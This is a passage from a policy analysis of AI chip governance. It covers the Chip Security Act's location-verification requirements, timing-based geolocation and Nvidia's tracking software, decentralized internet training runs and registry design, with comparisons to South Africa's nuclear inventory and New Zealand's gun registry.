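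President Trump also has to sign it. In November his administration commented on the chip bills in the package without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* describes a potential showdown between him and Congress.

### Most chips already abroad escape the main duty

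Eastland's sources said the bill changed little in the final negotiations, so a version from June 2026 is a reasonable guide to it. That version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), covers the advanced chips that US export controls already restrict, and computers containing them, if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It includes the H100 but excludes gaming cards, ordinary processors and chips for network switches.

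Commerce would have 210 days to recommend verification methods, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to finish it. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the duty would probably start in December 2027. By then, owners would already have bought about 127 million H100-equivalents if the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate.

From then on, a chip would need a "security mechanism" whenever somebody exported it, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. The June text neither exempts chips exported earlier nor requires owners to update them. In practice, a chip that stays with the same owner for the same use would not need the mechanism until it moves.

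| Chip | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|
| H100 shipped to Thailand in 2028 | Yes |
| H100 in Thailand since 2025, with the same owner and use | No |
| The same H100, sold to another company in Thailand in 2028 | Yes |
| H100 that stays in Texas | No |
| H100 shipped from Texas to Thailand in 2028 | Yes |

The bill takes its definition of a transfer from the existing export-control statute, so a change of customer might also trigger the duty, as it can under the US rule of November 2026.

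### A registry that Commerce could choose to keep

The bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to maintain a record of covered chips, including the location and current end user of each. This record would effectively be a compute registry.

It is unclear how far back the registry could go. Commerce could verify the ownership and location of any chip that "has been exported", which seems to include chips exported years ago. But it could demand information only about chips "being exported", re-exported or transferred, so a company that installed 5,000 H100s in 2024 could argue that it does not have to provide any. The bill also does not direct Commerce to apply any of its requirements to chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is.

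Commerce could let companies meet the duty without tracking software by accepting regular on-site audits or inventories, or regular statements from a US company that all its chips are accounted for. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The company statements might have to cover some existing chips, because the text refers to "all" covered chips. On a literal reading, a US cloud company with 30,000 older H100s in Thailand and 5,000 new ones would have to account for all 35,000.

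Commerce would have few people to check these statements. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need ten more staff to carry out the bill, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

### What timing a reply can prove

The bill also allows what it calls "ping-based" verification. A landmark server, which is a trusted machine in a known place, sends the chip a message, and the time the chip takes to reply sets an upper limit on its distance from the server.

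1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which proves that the reply came from that chip's key.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The number has to be random because otherwise the owner could record a reply in advance and play it back from somewhere else.

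Light covers about 300 km per millisecond (ms), and no signal can travel faster. If the reply arrives after 10 ms, the signal has covered at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. In general,

maximum distance in km = 150 × round trip in ms.

The chip is usually much closer than this, because signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 km per ms, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign the number. Officials should still use the speed of light, because they cannot rule out a faster route such as a radio link. An owner can make a chip look further away by adding delay but cannot reduce the time that light needs, so a chip in Shenzhen cannot pass for one in Singapore unless somebody has copied its key.

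Suppose the server is in Singapore. The nearest place in China likely to have a large data centre is Hainan island, nearly 2,000 km away, so a reply within 10 ms shows that the chip is not there. If the reply takes 20 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, far enough to be in Hainan or Shenzhen. A slow connection in Malaysia could cause the same delay, so this reply would not show that anyone had smuggled the chip. Officials could repeat the test and use the fastest reply, or try a server closer to the declared site.

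The method needs more servers near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city in under a millisecond to prove that it was not in China.

Even a successful timing test gives only a rough location. A reply received in Singapore within 10 ms could have come from Johor, Jakarta or Bangkok. The test would not show which building the chip is in, who owns it, whether a Chinese company is renting it, or where it was last month. Officials would still need an ordinary registry to record the owner and the site, and could then use the timing test as a rough check on the recorded site.

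### What software can add to an older chip

The test works only if the chip has a secret key that its owner cannot easily copy. Nvidia built one into the H100, and Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s. An update cannot properly add a protected key to a chip that lacks one, because the owner could copy a key delivered as ordinary software and use it on another machine.

Some H100s could also report how much work they do. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes adapting them as the cheapest way to measure a chip's computing. This method is also the least secure against a cheating owner, because Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and they are accessible through the chip's firmware. MIRI's draft treaty would use firmware tracking, among other methods, to find clusters.

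In December 2025, Nvidia described its own optional location software, which customers would install themselves. The software estimates a chip's location from delays in communicating with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for two older generations, Hopper and Ampere.

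The product, Fleet Intelligence, is now generally available. Nvidia describes it as a service for monitoring chips across data centres. A small program on each server sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud, which produces an inventory and warns of faults. The service can also use attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. But the service runs without attestation on Hopper chips, according to *RPM Installation*, Nvidia's guide for one version of the program.

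| Generation | Examples | Supported | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Not listed | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Nvidia's newest line | Yes | Yes |

This matters a lot for a census, which would have to cover many H100s. Without attestation, an inspector has to trust a program running on a machine the owner controls, and a skilled owner could make that program report H100s that had left the building. The demonstrations suggest that Nvidia could offer a stronger check for the H100, but they do not show that it would work across hundreds of thousands of machines with different settings.

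### Owners who decline the update

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, so that the Commerce Department could audit which chips they have and where. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a lot for a year-old product, but it equals only about 0.5% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

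The new requirement will presumably raise that number. It would cover part of the existing stock if Nvidia applied it to its customers' older chips as well as new orders. But Nvidia, like BIS, has little power over a company that needs no more chips, and it cannot update a machine that its owner keeps offline.

An optional update could give Commerce a list of mainly the chips it was never worried about. Smugglers are the owners most likely to refuse the software because they have the most to lose from installing it, while large American cloud companies have little reason to object.

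Officials could learn from the chips that do not reply if they had a list of all the chips that Nvidia and the server makers had sold. Suppose the list contains 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 3,000 of them to China, none of which ever reply. The table shows how useful a missing reply is to an investigator if 70% of lawful chips have the software, and if 98% do because the law requires it.

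| | Optional update | Compulsory update |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful chips with no reply | 29,100 | 1,940 |
| Smuggled chips with no reply | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Smuggled share of chips with no reply | 9% | 61% |

If the update were optional, most of the investigators' visits would be to lawful owners who had not installed it, whereas most visits under a compulsory update would lead to a missing chip. Even with a compulsory update, 1,940 lawful chips might be broken, in storage or on a private network. The June text allows for this by giving companies a reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they have to report a failed check.

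### Recall and retrofit

The June text does not direct Commerce to require location checks that involve physical changes to a chip. Stronger monitoring needs new hardware, which researchers have designed for a future treaty. Aarne and Petrie discuss flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in which a small extra processor would sit with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor the chip's instructions and data, and could prove what the chip had done or block work that broke an agreed rule.

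Owners could not add the location-checking device to their chips by downloading software. Governments would first need a census of older chips without the device, because otherwise somebody could collect them in a secret data centre and avoid the treaty's rules entirely. Governments could then recall the chips and retrofit them, or keep the unmodified ones on the register.

Aarne and Petrie expect the census to miss only a small share of data-centre chips, because a few companies own most of them. They think the system could still govern the most powerful models if small amounts of computing power stayed outside it. That is plausible for training, which takes many chips, but they also point out that an attacker might need to compromise only one chip to copy a powerful model out of the system.

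Inspectors would have to check the retrofitting work too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one finished device in 1,000 very thoroughly. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1000). If somebody had tampered with only 50, the chance would be about 5%.

A recall would also leave owners without their machines for a time. An H100 that costs $25,000 and lasts five years loses about $14 of its value a day. Taking it out of service for two weeks would cost about $190, or $380,000 for an operator with 2,000 of them, excluding the new parts. Aarne and Petrie use security costs of 5–10% of the chip's price as an example for new devices, which would add $1,250 to $2,500 per H100. Opening up a finished server to add the parts would probably cost more.

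Time is a bigger problem than cost. In 2024 Aarne and colleagues estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind and that widespread deployment would take another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeated these estimates. It still classed on-chip metering, which keeps a count of a chip's operations that the owner cannot alter, as needing research and development.

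If companies started work in January 2027, the hardware would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips sold by the end of 2026 would already have reached the end of a five-year life. The four years for deployment are presumably based on owners replacing old chips at the usual pace, so a recall might be quicker. Even so, a recall would do more for chips sold while the hardware was still in development than for those running today. For today's chips, governments would mostly have to rely on software and inspections.

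### Industry's objections

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because attackers could use any hidden way into a chip. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia was arguing against kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely.

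That is a good argument against a kill switch but a weaker one against a timing test, which only needs the chip to sign a number. The June text also states that it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. A location program could still have bugs, and a list of every advanced chip's location would be valuable to spies and thieves.

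China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. Buyers elsewhere could have similar doubts and choose a Chinese supplier instead. The bill would let Commerce waive its requirements if they put too great a burden on US competitiveness, but only if foreign chips were already available in large enough numbers.

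Industry groups have also argued that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could certainly comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

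The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and to Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks are technically feasible. It also objects to the trade groups' demand for proof at global scale before the law takes effect, since nobody can produce that proof without first deploying the software widely. This reply is fair, and Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence has made the trade groups' objection harder to sustain for new chips. The industry has a better case on older chips, because Nvidia's software still offers no attestation on them.

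The cost to companies is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office expects the cost of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year, but that figure excludes conditions attached to export licences, which could account for much of the spending on security mechanisms. In September 2026 CSET, the Georgetown research centre, found that signal-based checks were the cheapest of the main options, according to Infobae. Software can be copied onto more chips at little cost, whereas inspectors have to visit them in person.

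Some critics, speaking to Export Compliance Daily or writing elsewhere, worry less about this bill than about the more intrusive chip controls that location tracking could lead to. Foster has given them some reason to worry, as he plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting.

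## Small clusters, consumer GPUs and training over the internet

A law that covered every advanced processor would apply to chips in university laboratories and gamers' homes as well as data centres. Whether a registry needs to include those chips depends on how much people can do with small, scattered machines. Since 2024, several groups have openly trained language models on chips in many places, linked only by the internet. Their runs show how much scattered capacity has achieved so far and help in judging what a registry should count.

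### Which public runs used the internet

Chips in one cluster exchange data constantly over connections 100 to 1,000 times faster than the internet links these groups use. A group that trains over the internet has to cut that traffic drastically.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to train a model over the internet. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200s could join, and each participant held a complete copy of the model. In each round, participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then took about 70 seconds to exchange compressed updates. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run.

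Pluralis Research instead cut its model into seven slices, so that each machine needed to hold only one and a gaming card could be enough. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributors' machines, mostly consumer GPUs, took part over 40 days, alongside machines that Pluralis ran itself. Another company, Macrocosmos, also sliced its model, Orion-100B, and spread it over single A100s in five US data centres. It stopped the run after about two days because of the cost (Cruz, *Orion-100B*).

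The total computation of a training run is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or 4.8 × 10^23, operations.

| Run | Model size (parameters) | Chips at one time | Total operations |
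|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | About 160 B200s at most rounds' limit | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | Mixed, equal to about 41 H100s on average | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 48 A100s | 6.6 × 10^20 |

Orion-100B trained the largest model but used less than a seven-hundredth as much computation as Covenant-72B, so a model's size is a poor guide to how much hardware was used to train it.

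Prime Intellect, a US company, trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, it used more than 800 machines to generate practice answers for an existing model. Its openly published successor, INTELLECT-3, has over 100 billion parameters, according to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that this model was trained in a centralised setting, so it is not evidence of what scattered chips can do.

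The Marin project is "open" in another sense: it publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run on compute donated by a single foundation. The model uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B's training took.

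### A thousandth of the frontier

Covenant-72B is respectable by the standards of a few years ago. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model of similar size. Meta's model did better on some other tests. Clark (2026) wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned now.

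The leading models use far more computation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies that xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run known in late 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. If the largest runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, they now use over 5,000 times as many. The difference in hardware is similar. Colossus 2 runs 550,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, about 3,400 times the 160 in a full round of Covenant-72B.

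Training over the internet had been growing much faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020. Epoch AI calculated that it would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held, but thought it unlikely to do so this decade. The methods could probably handle much larger models, but the difficulty would be finding enough chips.

The runs of 2026 suggest that growth may already have slowed, though a year is too short to be sure of a trend. Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs through 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, and Covenant-72B falls within that range. Twentyfold growth would have produced a run of around 10^25. Pluralis's next model was larger than Pluralis-8B, but *What is Agora?* by Pluralis reports that it was trained on only 62.4 billion tokens, so the run used less than a fifth as much computation.

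Scattered machines also waste some of their capacity. Pluralis-8B processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as H100s in one place would have. Epoch AI estimates that, with the method used in many of these runs, 10,000 participants might need six times as much computation as a central cluster to reach the same quality. A company that can afford a large data centre therefore has little reason to train this way.

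### Chip, site, owner or run

A registry could require a declaration for each chip, site, owner, or set of machines working together. The table shows how each option would apply to Covenant-72B.

| Unit | Who declares | What they declare |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | The owner of each B200 | Perhaps 560 chips over the run, if 70 participants each used a different set of eight |
| Site | The operator of each building | All the AI chips in the building, including the eight in the run |
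| Owner | Each participant, or the cloud company it rents from | All the chips it owns, wherever they are |
| Machines working together | The organiser, or the participants jointly | Up to about 160 B200s, with members that change between rounds |

Registering individual chips would give inspectors the serial numbers they need, but officials would still have to decide which chips to include. A registry of data-centre chips would cover the B200s used for Covenant-72B and the A100s used for Orion-100B, but not the gaming cards used for Pluralis-8B.

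Registering by site would reveal the least about these runs. Eight B200s and their share of a server draw about 11 kilowatts, so a room containing nothing else would be far below the EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold. If the participant rented space in a large data centre, the building's total would not show its eight chips separately.

Registering chips by owner would cover the most computing power with the fewest forms. Cruz puts the cost of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour, and many participants in Covenant-72B probably rented their chips. If so, the cloud companies that own those chips would have had to declare them.

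Even Pluralis-8B, with its hundreds of contributors, depended heavily on one organisation. According to live figures that Pluralis published during the run, 61 machines at one point had a combined speed equal to about 29 H100s, and Pluralis operated 92% of that capacity. If it also owned the machines, a single declaration would have covered about 26 H100-equivalents, leaving two or three for the outside contributors. That moment may not have been typical, since average capacity over the whole run was about 40% higher and contributors may have supplied much of the difference.

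Officials would learn that a run was happening only under the last definition. The draft treaty uses it, and the US rule of November 2026 has a narrower version for linked data centres. Under the treaty, a full round of Covenant-72B would count as about 364 H100-equivalents. Each participant would also have to register on its own, because eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, just above the threshold of 16. Orion-100B's 48 chips together equal only about 15 H100s, which is below the threshold. But they have 3,840 gigabytes of fast memory, three times the limit that MIRI later added, so the newer test would cover them.

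The machines in a training run over the internet are hard to register because they keep joining and leaving. Machines joined the Pluralis-8B run 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, or about 32 changes a day. A list that governments update every 90 days, as the treaty proposes, would never match the machines taking part.

The organiser may already have a better list of machines. Avraham and colleagues describe a central service that checked each machine's memory and internet connection, assigned it part of the model and recorded the contributor's account. A second program logged which machines were present over time. Pluralis could have given officials a fairly detailed history of the run, although it did not control contributors' machines and relied partly on what their software reported.

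Covenant AI would have had more difficulty. It coordinated its run through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, which identified participants by number. These numbers can pass from one participant to another, so Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 participants contributed.

The most practical arrangement is probably to require owners to declare their chips, with site and serial numbers, and organisers to report large training runs separately. Chips change owner or building fairly rarely, so an annual or quarterly declaration can stay reasonably accurate, but a run can gain and lose members every hour. Any threshold gives people who want to avoid oversight a reason to stay below it, but separate reports would at least cover organisers who work openly, as all of these did.

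### How much capacity is in small holdings

None of the counts of AI compute includes all the world's gaming cards, but a single card can be compared with an H100. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that Nvidia's 3090, a gaming card, performs about 35.6 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. That is a TPP of about 1,140, so 14 cards would match one H100. The card is faster on shorter numbers, so the true number of cards needed is somewhat lower. Using the 32-bit figure, every 10 million 3090s would add about 720,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.6% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

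Far less of that capacity has ever been used for a single job. An earlier Pluralis run used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs, which would equal about 120 H100s if they were all 3090s and all took part at once. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on home computers, holds the record for volunteer computing. It peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, about as many as 2,500 H100s can perform on 16-bit numbers.

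University clusters are larger but still small. Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* reports that one model used 192 H100s on the university's Marlowe cluster. If a thousand universities each had that many, they would hold 192,000 H100s, or about 1% of the compute sold by the end of 2025. Most universities probably have fewer.

Some researchers share machines instead. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison that breaks training jobs into small pieces and distributes them nationwide. Governments also provide much bigger shared machines. Simpson's *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (2026) describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on public infrastructure in the EU. Facilities like that should be easy for a registry to find.

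Small firms' holdings are the least certain of any category. Whatever the five biggest owners do not hold is split among small firms, xAI, large Chinese companies and the bigger specialist cloud companies, so small firms could hold more than all universities combined and still have a minor part of the total.

### Why registering gaming cards would find little

Officials would need to register about 1.4 million RTX 3090 consumer GPUs to cover as much computing power as one cluster of 100,000 H100s. If each entry took ten minutes to process, the work would keep about 130 people busy for a year, which is 13 times the extra staff expected for the whole Chip Security Act. Nearly all the owners would be using their cards to play games, and they would have to report every time they sold a card, gave it away or threw it out.

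Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer chips if they made some effort to prevent stockpiling. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a state or large company used gaming cards on a large scale. Large companies already avoid these cards for legal and practical reasons, even though they may offer more computing for the money.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that officials could ask distributors to show that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary customers, instead of registering every card. They also suggest giving manufacturers incentives to limit what most consumer chips can do, as is already done with games consoles. Neither measure would help much with cards already sold, which they consider impractical to recall.

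It is also hard to decide which consumer hardware a register should cover. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes using consumer Macs to generate practice answers for a small model, whose success rate on new problems rose from 29% to 63%. A register of every machine that can help train a model would have to include ordinary home computers.

### The case that small machines add up

The concern about consumer hardware is that enough people pooling it could train a powerful model. Epoch AI calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to the computation used to train GPT-4. That assumes the network devotes all of its speed to training. In Pluralis's live figures, machines achieved only about a fifth of their theoretical speed, which would reduce the total to around 4 × 10^24, still four times the level at which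 the draft treaty would ban training.

Paying people to contribute hardware could attract more of it than relying on volunteers does. Epoch AI estimates that the equipment behind Bitcoin, whose owners earn cryptocurrency for running it, is worth about $30 billion. The same sum would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centres, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations. Covenant AI's system also rewarded participants, and new ones joined quickly when others left. Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that today's training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. It warns that such networks limit which models governments can regulate if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres.

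How much this matters depends on what the rules are for. Aarne and Petrie expect whoever has the most compute to stay ahead and to use that lead partly for defence. Rules would then need to cover only the most powerful models, which will probably keep coming from large data centres. The draft treaty instead sets fixed limits, and training Covenant-72B has already taken almost half the computation the treaty would allow. A government enforcing a fixed limit would need to care about much smaller holdings.

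But registering every gaming card would still be an inefficient way to find a run like this. Thousands of strangers cannot train a model together unless somebody publishes the software and tells them how to join, and finding that organiser is easier than tracking every card that might take part.

### What a good census might miss

Aarne and Petrie argue that a census could reduce unaccounted-for compute to an amount comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. If so, it would make little sense for governments to spend much more on finding the last few data-centre chips while leaving gaming cards alone.

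If a census missed 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 200,000 would remain unregistered. That is less than the computing power of 3 million 3090s, so the claim is plausible if it refers to all the gaming cards people own. But those 200,000 would still have 80 times the peak capacity of Folding@home. To reduce unregistered capacity to Folding@home's peak, officials could miss only about one H100-equivalent in 8,000.

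Unregistered data-centre chips are also easier to use than gaming cards. One owner could have thousands of these chips in a single building, already connected by fast cables. Gaming cards with the same total computing power would be spread across tens of thousands of homes, and their owners would all have to agree to take part.

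## Two older censuses: nuclear material in South Africa and firearms in New Zealand

Nobody has carried out a full census of AI chips, but officials in other fields have counted existing holdings. In 1991 South Africa gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of its nuclear material, which the agency was still checking two years later. New Zealand began registering privately owned guns in 2023 and has given individual owners five years to comply.

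### South Africa lists its uranium

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars all but five countries from having nuclear weapons, on 10 July 1991. It signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA on 16 September. Four days later the agency's member states called for checks that the country's inventory was complete, according to *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos.

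The government submitted its list on 30 October, only six weeks after signing. The Atomic Energy Corporation, a state company, owned 14 of the 15 facilities listed. The IAEA already had safeguards on the country's power station and research reactor, so its team concentrated on the plants that enriched uranium or processed the enriched material. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes what the team did.

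Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and a bomb needs a much higher concentration. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into an enriched product and leftover depleted uranium. It does not create or destroy uranium-235, so the amounts should balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

If the right-hand side is too small, somebody has either hidden material or measured badly. South Africa's pilot plant had measured its enriched product carefully but had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, which its managers considered nearly worthless.

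Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235, and 270 kg of that ends up in the enriched product. The other 441 kg should be in the 99.7 tonnes of depleted uranium, at a concentration of 0.44%. If a careless measurement gives 0.42%, about 22 kg will seem to be missing. The IAEA treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as potentially enough for a bomb.

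The team found apparent discrepancies of this kind at both enrichment plants. It did not publish their size.

### What old operating records could prove

The team could also check production without measuring depleted uranium. It could estimate how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant had been capable of making, using records of when each part was running, what went in and out, and how much electricity the plant used. Secretly making more would have required more running time or power. To hide this, the plant's operators would have had to falsify years of different records and keep them consistent.

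South Africa at first offered only the pilot plant's operating records. The team said that was not enough, and the government added accounts from both plants, a history of uranium movements and the company's yearly figures for missing material. The agreement required operators to keep records for only five years, but many of the records went back to the mid-1970s. There were too many to read in full, so the team checked some at random and concentrated on periods when production had gone up or down.

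In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. Explaining most of the pilot plant's discrepancy took another year. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team examined many thousands of records and technical reports on how the plant's unusual process lost uranium through chemical reactions.

| Date | Event or conclusion | Months since the declaration |
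|---|---|---|
| October 1991 | South Africa declares its inventory | 0 |
| September 1992 | No evidence that anything is missing from the list, but neither enrichment plant's uranium-235 balances | 10 |
| March 1993 | South Africa discloses its former weapons programme | 17 |
| September 1993 | Pilot plant's balance is consistent, and the weapons uranium is back under safeguards | 22 |
| September 1993 | Second plant's discrepancy is still open | 22 |

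The agency had given the second plant lower priority because it was designed to make only low-enriched uranium. By September 1993 inspectors had made 22 trips to South Africa and carried out more than 150 inspections. Even after this much work on 15 facilities, the agency said only that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent, which is weaker than saying that nothing was missing.

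### The weapons programme came to light later

On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then scrapped them. It had completed six and made part of a seventh. Workers had melted down the uranium and returned the last of it to the Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991, ten days before the safeguards agreement.

The declaration was therefore apparently complete, even though the government was still hiding what it had used the uranium for. The agreement required South Africa to list what it held in September 1991, and by then the weapons no longer existed.

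Inspectors had come close to discovering the weapons programme. In 1992 the agency asked to see an air force target range at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. Its team took environmental samples and found no evidence of nuclear tests. No tests had taken place there, but the programme had dug two test shafts at the site in the 1970s, which the 1992 report does not mention. The inspectors also did not visit the Circle that year. The state arms company had made most of the weapons at this complex, about 15 km from the main nuclear site.

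After the announcement, the team returned three times with weapons experts. It compared the arms company's records with the Atomic Energy Corporation's and concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for weapons had come back. The government had destroyed most of the classified documents by the day before the announcement. But logbooks for the weapons survived, and inspectors matched their identification numbers to the remaining parts.

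Staff kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium sent to the weapons programme because they thought of it as ordinary metal. The agency also never saw shipping documents for some imported uranium, because South Africa wanted to keep its suppliers' names secret.

### Uranium leaves traces and chips don't

Some of this carries over well to AI chips. South Africa's records were best for its most valuable material, and companies have financial reasons to keep track of chips that cost $25,000 each. Chips are also easier to account for, because inspectors can count them and read their serial numbers, while uranium has to be weighed and its concentration measured. Comparing sellers' records with declarations, as the draft treaty on superintelligence proposes, is similar to balancing accounts of uranium-235, but without the measurement error.

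The number of holders is a bigger difference. The five largest owners of AI compute are reasonably comparable to the Atomic Energy Corporation, since each is one organisation with central records. But they own only about 71% of the world's AI compute. The rest belongs to an unknown number of companies, universities and governments, many of which have probably not kept 15 years of paperwork.

The comparison between chips and nuclear material is weakest on past use. Handling uranium can leave particles that inspectors detect years later, even in an empty building, which is why the team took samples at Vastrap. An H100 that trained a banned model last year looks the same as one that ran a chatbot. Electricity bills might show that the chip was running, but only logs would show what it was doing, and its owner can delete them.

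South Africa also wanted inspectors to believe it. It let them visit every site they asked for and gave them a standing invitation to return. SIPRI (2023), a study from a Stockholm institute that researches arms control, considers the country alongside Iraq and Libya. Iraq had to give inspectors a "Full, Final and Complete Declaration" in the 1990s and ended up submitting several. An operator hiding smuggled chips would probably behave more like Iraq than like South Africa.

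Mauricio Baker draws on a wider set of agreements in a 2023 report on nuclear arms control, and argues that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. The preparation would include affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and an incomplete early system that governments could quickly extend if they found the political will.

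South Africa's case supports starting with an incomplete system. The IAEA had been inspecting the country's research reactor under a 1967 agreement, so the two sides had worked together for more than 20 years before the agency asked South Africa to declare the rest of its nuclear material. No such arrangement exists for AI chips. Baker's comparison is also mainly about governments, so it is less reassuring for a census that has to find thousands of small private owners.

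### New Zealand knew the owners but not the guns

New Zealand had about 235,000 licensed gun owners when its registry opened on 24 June 2023. Until then the police licensed owners but recorded only a few types of gun, such as pistols and military-style semi-automatics. Nobody knew how many ordinary rifles and shotguns there were, according to the Christchurch Royal Commission of Inquiry's *The extent to which evaluation is called for*. The commission investigated the 2019 attacks on two mosques, which led parliament to pass the registry law.

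Owners must register their firearms, including broken ones, as well as major parts and prohibited magazines. Antiques and ordinary airguns are exempt, Pointon reported in the Rotorua Daily Post. Failing to provide information without a reasonable excuse can lead to a NZ$10,000 fine. Knowingly giving false information can lead to a NZ$20,000 fine or two years in prison.

Licence holders who have no guns must declare that too, according to the Firearms Safety Authority, the police unit that ran the registry until September 2026. Officials therefore know whom to contact if somebody has sent nothing by the deadline. The US draft rule of 2024 had no equivalent requirement for companies without large clusters.

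Individual owners have until 24 June 2028, but some events bring the deadline forward. The Firearms Safety Authority's *What needs to be registered?* (2023) gives these examples:

- applying for or renewing a licence
- importing, exporting or making a gun
- buying, selling, hiring or receiving one
- losing one, having it stolen or destroying it
- changing address
- facing enforcement action under the gun law

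In New Zealand, someone who buys a rifle has to register it within 30 days, along with every other gun they have, according to TheLawyerMag's *Government releases regulations for the first comprehensive Digital Firearms Registry*. The US rule of November 2026 has no such requirement for chips. If it did, a cloud company in Thailand that received 5,000 new H100s would also have to report the 30,000 it installed there in 2025.

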